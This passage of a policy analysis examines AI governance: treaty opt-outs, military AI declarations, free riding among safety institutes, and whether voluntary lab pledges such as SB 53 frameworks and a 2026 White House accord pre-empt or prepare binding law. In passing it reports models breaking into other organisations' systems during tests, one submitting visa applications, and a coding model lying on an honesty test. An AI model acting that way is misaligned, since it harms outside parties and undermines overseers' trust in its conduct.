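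The drafters also wrote that they expected governments choosing the second option to develop their approach "over time" as their regulation of the private sector evolved. Defenders of free choice likewise argue that obligations will grow, but the treaty does little to bring this about. A government may amend its declaration at any time, and can switch to the looser option as easily as to the stricter one. In the ILO, by contrast, a state that gives up an optional exception cannot reclaim it. The main pressure to do more will come from the reports that each government must give the others within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that.

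So far the concession has brought in signatures but no obligations. None of the five signatories from outside Europe has ratified the treaty. Only the EU has, and it did not need the looser option because its own law already regulated companies. Two years is not long for a treaty, so this could change, but the United States signed under the Biden administration, and the next administration has shown little interest in such rules.

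### Fewer countries sign the military texts

The summits on military AI have gone in the opposite direction from the general AI summits. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, and the United States promoted its own declaration. Neither the summit texts nor the declaration is binding.

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
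| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, final version November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

Under the US-led declaration, armed forces should test AI systems throughout the systems' life cycles, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. These measures closely follow the Pentagon's existing principles, so they called for little change by the United States, though they may have called for more by countries without such a policy.

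A February 2023 draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise separately in 2022, so the omission did not release them from it. The second REAIM text, the Seoul blueprint, restored the call for human control and gave more practical detail than the first, from The Hague. China endorsed only the first.

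At A Coruña, in Spain, governments considered about 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments. According to Reuters, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will restrict themselves less. His account fits the fall in support as the texts became more concrete. But the American government had also changed since Seoul, and its refusal may have had more to do with its general dislike of such agreements than with any particular principle.

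In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) used China's refusal at Seoul as evidence that authoritarian states will not join agreements on AI. They argued that the United States should keep talking to other countries but accept no binding limits, because rivals would use the time to catch up. China's record does not support such a general claim, since China endorsed three of the four general summit declarations and the first REAIM text. But these were all easy to accept, so endorsing them is little evidence of whether China would keep a promise that slowed its own labs. The same doubt has applied to the United States since A Coruña.

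### What free riding between governments would look like

In the six-party model, free riding is easy to spot because each party's effort is a number. Governments have never agreed on each country's fair share of AI safety work, so it is harder to show that a country is doing less than its share. A government might do little because it expects others to protect it, or because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, as McBride and Thierer do. Scholefield and colleagues cite the worry that competition could lead states to neglect safety, but this is only a prediction.

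Suppose one country requires three months of outside testing before a lab releases a model and its neighbour requires none. A lab that moves to the neighbour brings it jobs and tax revenue, while people everywhere share the added risk. Some governments advertise light rules. Vance did so in part of his speech, and even Twycross, while defending Britain's ambition to legislate, promised to "minimise burden on businesses".

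We lack evidence that labs move for this reason. The United States already had the leading labs before any of these texts existed, and McBride and Thierer attribute its lead to American industry, science, infrastructure and capital. They also report that some companies have refused to release models to European consumers. This shows that strict rules can reduce a country's access to products, which may tempt governments to loosen them, but these companies withheld models rather than relocating. A better test would be whether a lab moved its training or launches after one country tightened its safety rules, and whether the country it moved to had relaxed its own.

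A government that withheld AI test results from other countries would not obviously break its word, because leaders at the Seoul summit intended to share information about models' capabilities and risks only "as appropriate". For example, a government institute might discover that a model can help with a cyberattack and warn only the company and its own country's security services. Other countries would remain exposed while the first fixed its systems. The government may have a good reason to withhold the result, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker.

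There is some evidence of sharing. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model together and published what they had learned about their methods. But anyone could download that model, so sharing the results revealed little that was secret. Stronger evidence would be a government passing on damaging findings about an unreleased model from one of its own companies. Outsiders would rarely hear about this, and even more rarely about a result that a government withheld. Sometimes an institute has nothing to share. According to McBride and Thierer, companies refused to give the first institutes early access to their models.

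Relying on other countries' institutes is the easiest of the three to observe. According to the UK government at the time, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all set up AI safety institutes by the Seoul summit. Scholefield and colleagues later listed institutes or similar bodies in six countries and the EU. Most of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement were not on the list, though South Korea had also opened an institute by then.

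It may be sensible for governments to rely on one another's tests of AI models. If a set of tests costs $2 million and six governments each run it, they spend $12 million to learn roughly the same thing. If one runs it and shares the results, they save $10 million. The other five are free riding only if they give nothing in return. They could contribute money or staff, or run tests in their own languages, a need that ministers at Seoul recognised. Britain seems to contribute more than its share. Its AI safety institute opened an office in California to work with American companies, so British taxpayers help pay to test models whose profits go mainly to the United States.

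Relying on other countries' tests can also create false confidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A government with no testers of its own may find it harder to judge what a reassuring result from abroad doesn't cover.

No public evidence shows whether the countries that test would do more if the others contributed, so although the work is unevenly divided, it is unclear whether free riding has reduced it.

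### Did governments trade depth for breadth?

There is little sign that governments removed duties on dangerous models to win more signatures at the general summits, even though the number of countries more than tripled as those duties almost disappeared. The leaked Paris draft was already thin more than a week before the summit, and the United States still refused to sign. France and India also had different priorities from Britain. India mainly wanted to give more countries access to AI, which would have attracted many developing countries whatever the text said about risk.

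The Seoul summit is evidence against a simple trade-off between how specific a commitment is and how many countries support it. The ministers' statement covered severe risks and thresholds and was more specific about dangerous models than the leaders' declaration, yet almost three times as many countries supported it. Most of those countries had no frontier lab, so a promise to promote outside evaluations of models developed at home required nothing of them. This fits Gilligan's point about unequal obligations, but the few countries with demanding duties still have to accept them. The United States and China are the difficult countries to sign up, and only the United States signed at Seoul.

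The Council of Europe's treaty comes closer to a real trade, since its drafters gave governments a looser option for companies and left out most national security work. A trade may also be necessary to get both great powers to sign a military text, because neither endorsed the most concrete one. Governments have not shown in any of these cases that an easy first text leads to a more demanding second one. Commitments at the general summits clearly deepened only once, between Bletchley and Seoul, and the increase did not last.

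### What would settle it

What governments do at home would be better evidence of a ratchet than a stronger declaration at the next summit, because they have already dropped one set of duties after announcing it. Researchers could record what each of the 27 governments that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul did to promote outside evaluations in the two years before May 2024 and the two years after. They could then compare these governments with Brazil, China and Ireland, which signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul statement. The comparison would be weak because it covers so few countries and EU rules also apply in Ireland, but it would at least show whether the Seoul statement, the most demanding summit text, had any visible effect.

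The Council of Europe's treaty allows a clearer test because governments must declare their choice publicly. If Ukraine and other countries that take the looser option later extend the treaty's principles to companies, the drafters' hope will have been met. If governments stay with that option for a decade, or switch to it from the stricter one, letting them choose will have kept obligations low. The test requires a record of each country's rules on the day it ratifies, because a government can comply by keeping the rules it already has.

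Free riding would be easier to measure if testing institutes kept a common log of what they tested, what it cost, who received the results and how long that took. They could publish it after a delay and leave out dangerous details. If a few countries paid for nearly all the tests and cut back when others refused to contribute, free riding would be reducing safety. If the same countries kept expanding their work anyway, the split in costs would be unfair but much less harmful.

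## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding AI rules or take their place?

A voluntary pledge can make a law seem unnecessary, because companies already appear to be dealing with the danger. It can also make a law easier to pass, because legislators can copy a practice that companies have tried and no longer have much reason to oppose.

### Pre-empting a law or preparing one

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled the first effect, pre-emption, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, people must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get a law passed. Companies can avoid the law by doing just enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

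Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10 and campaigning for it would cost 4. A successful campaign would leave people 6 better off, so companies can prevent it with a promise worth slightly more than 6. If campaigning cost 9, a promise worth slightly more than 1 would be enough. If it cost more than 10, nobody would campaign and the companies would not need to promise anything.

The public does not lose from pre-emption in this model, since people accept the promise only if it leaves them at least as well off as a campaign would. Companies also do more than they would without the threat of a law. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which gave companies more reason to fear regulation.

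But people must be able to tell what a promise is worth. If they think it is worth 6 when it is worth 2, they give up a campaign that would have left them 4 better off. Companies may also break the promise once the campaign is over. Both problems are more serious for AI than for chemicals, because American factories must report their toxic emissions, while AI labs have no comparable measure of safety to report.

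The second effect, preparation, depends on companies wanting their rivals to face the same rules. In the six-party model, every party would be better off under a law that required an effort of 6 from all of them. A lab that already keeps a demanding promise should therefore welcome a law that makes its competitors keep it too.

| | If pledges mainly pre-empt laws | If pledges mainly prepare them |
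|---|---|---|
| When companies make pledges | When a law looks likely | Even when no law is in prospect |
| What happens to bills | They stall, and opponents cite the pledge | They copy the pledge |
| How signatories respond to a law based on their pledge | They oppose it | They support it |
| What happens when the threat of a law fades | The pledge weakens | The practice continues |

A pledge could also do some of both, if legislators pass a law but require only what companies already do.

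### An executive order that lasted fifteen months

The White House commitments of 2023 led to a binding rule within about three months. The White House (2024) said President Joe Biden's executive order that October "built on the voluntary commitments" of 15 companies. The order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026). Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI showed they shared information on risks with the government, so the order required more of most companies than they had shown they were doing.

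Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The voluntary pledges had quickly led to a rule, but a president can revoke an executive order as easily as a company can abandon a pledge.

### What California and New York copied

State laws have proved more durable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, much of which began as voluntary pledges, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December. Both laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it.

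| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | Its risk thresholds and safeguards |
| Follow the framework | Seoul, 2024 | When to change it, as long as it publishes its reasons |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | White House, 2023 | How thoroughly it tests the model |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | None with a deadline | Little |
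| Protect employees who report serious dangers | None | Little |

The law adds a penalty for ignoring a framework, which could matter in practice. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could penalise xAI then, but California's attorney general could now take such a case to court.

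However, the penalty is small, at no more than $1 million per violation. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Because each company still writes its own framework, the law can also discourage ambitious promises. In the earlier example, one lab pledges ten safety tests and runs all ten, while its rival pledges thirty and runs twenty-four. If both pledges were in legally binding frameworks, only the rival would risk a fine, even though it ran more than twice as many tests.

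Anthropic avoided this risk by writing two documents. It had endorsed SB 53, as the preparation account predicts, but shortly before the law took effect it published a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause from its voluntary policy, and SB 53 did not address this change.

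Gallagher, whose organisation tracks breaches of corporate AI policies, concludes that Anthropic tried to commit to as little as possible under the law. A more charitable explanation is that any company's lawyers would warn against making an experimental promise legally enforceable, and that the separate document let Anthropic keep making stricter promises. Using a single document might not have saved the promise to pause, because SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it explains why.

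California's experience suggests that legislators would not have passed something stricter if the labs had never written frameworks. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it. The realistic alternative to a law based on the labs' own frameworks may therefore have been no law. Gallagher likewise thinks that passing anything required working with the industry's approach.

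There is also a case for leaving the details to companies. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices. But an outside body could still write the standards. In the United States, a private board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against. A similar body for AI could set a minimum that every framework had to meet and raise it as testing improved.

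### A European code with a law behind it

In Europe, the AI Act came before the voluntary EU code. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets the Act's duties, which also bind companies that refuse to sign. The European Commission has warned those companies to expect more requests for information.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

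This arrangement removes much of the gain from staying out, which the White House and Seoul pledges could not do. It also makes pre-emption harder, because signing the code doesn't replace the law. The remaining danger is that the Commission will accept minimal compliance from signatories, and after only a few months of enforcement it is too early to tell whether it will.

### The White House accord

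The American accord of September 2026 looks much more like pre-emption of binding rules. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

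Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the pledge. Microsoft's leader, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments, so they do not object to pledges in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The original text gave no dates for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

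| September commitment | December deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
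| An independent board committee that receives the teams' and auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties and set no penalties.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main architect of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between him and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Meta had rejected the whole EU code 14 months earlier, so its role fits the prediction that companies write their own rules to avoid stricter ones.

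The politicians who backed the accord also opposed legislation. On the day of the signing, Trump said that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that a House task force's earlier ideas for laws had been "rendered obsolete". Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation.

Trump's opposition to AI laws long predates the accord, so the accord can't have caused it. In March 2026 the White House had already asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If a federal safety law had no chance while Trump was president, the accord did not replace one. It could still weaken the case for state laws, or for a federal law under the next president.

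Parts of the accord also look like preparation for binding rules. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time, and Zuckerberg called the text "a start". The accord also includes a promise to hire an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not require. If the audits work, legislators will have a practice to copy and evidence of what it costs.

Opinions of the accord divide along similar lines. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but also sees unanswered questions. Wheeler's objection is stronger for now, because a company that chooses both its controls and what its auditor may examine can pass an audit without becoming much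 safer.

### What a deadline adds

The December dates make the accord easier to check. Before then, a company without an auditor could say it still planned to hire one. From January 2027, outsiders can ask for the auditor's name.

A deadline for hiring an auditor does not make the audit more thorough. One lab could hire an auditor on 30 December to spend two weeks reading its policy documents, while another could sign a contract on 10 January that gave its auditor six months of access to unreleased models. Only the first lab would have met the deadline, though the second had accepted far closer scrutiny. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

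The January deadlines are even looser. Each company writes its own "minimum internal standards", so it can choose standards it already meets. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board review, so a company whose board never met could truthfully say it had tried.

The accord will also change some companies' practices more than others'. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had a board committee on safety, so a promise to have one added little. An outside auditor of model safety may be a bigger step for Nvidia, whose main business is chips.

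The deadlines might still lead to deeper commitments if the companies publish enough for outsiders to compare them. If one auditor got access to internal models and another saw only documents, journalists and customers could ask why. But none of the December milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

### Voluntary review and compulsory withdrawal

The government put much more pressure on the labs in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework under which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Fortune (2026), Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier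 version in May because he feared it would reduce the American lead over China.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models became available again on 1 July, after Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

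The order sets no penalty for refusing a review, but a lab that saw Anthropic lose 19 days of sales would have good reason to cooperate. If early access delayed a launch by 10 days and refusing risked a 19-day withdrawal, a lab that cared only about lost time would cooperate when it put the chance of withdrawal above 53 percent. If the lab could share the model while finishing its own tests, early access wouldn't delay the launch, and even a small chance of withdrawal would be reason enough to cooperate.

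A pledge that a lab makes under threat is voluntary in law but much less so in practice. If the lab keeps it, that supports Downs and colleagues' view that demanding commitments need a threat behind them, but it is weak evidence of what labs would do if they could safely refuse. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies promise more when the alternative looks worse, which suggests that such pressure can be useful.

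Pressure from officials has disadvantages that a law would not have. The government finished its review framework by August but did not publish it, and Forlini quotes a former official's criticism of "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor pointed out that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. A lab cannot easily challenge a decision when it does not know the criteria. Legislators also cannot copy a procedure they have not seen, so secrecy weakens the main way a voluntary scheme could lead to a law.

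The accord has similar pressure behind it. In October, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the leaders of the AI task force warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week. Companies therefore know that the government may punish them, but not for what or how severely. Some may do more than a clear rule would require, while others may focus on staying on good terms with officials.

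### Bills before Congress

The accord has not stopped members of Congress from proposing laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
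| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator could evaluate and block models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act resembles what some labs have offered or proposed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, and the Act would make a version of that promise binding on them and their rivals. The preparation account predicts this, although the drafters may have reached the same ideas independently. Only one Republican backs the Act, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

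### What would settle it

A survey experiment could quickly test the first step in pre-emption. Researchers would tell some participants, chosen at random, about the White House accord, then ask everyone whether they supported a law requiring outside audits. Lower support among those told about the accord would mean that the pledge makes a law seem less necessary. Researchers could tell a third group both about the accord and that it has no penalties. If support was higher in this group than among those told only about the accord, pre-emption would depend partly on people overestimating what the companies had promised.

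Many state legislatures are considering bills on frontier safety, which the accord covers, and on chatbots, which it does not. To test how the accord affects lawmakers, researchers could compare how far each kind of bill progressed in the two years before September 2026 and the two years after. If only the frontier bills slowed down, and their opponents cited the accord, it probably took the place of some laws. Researchers would have to allow for any new federal attempt to override state laws, which could also slow the frontier bills.

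Preparation is easier to trace because bills leave a record of drafts. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the accord's last deadline. If the task force recommends making outside audits compulsory, and the companies that have already hired auditors support this, the accord will have done what Zuckerberg said it would. If the companies oppose a law that requires only what they have promised, they probably valued the freedom to stop.
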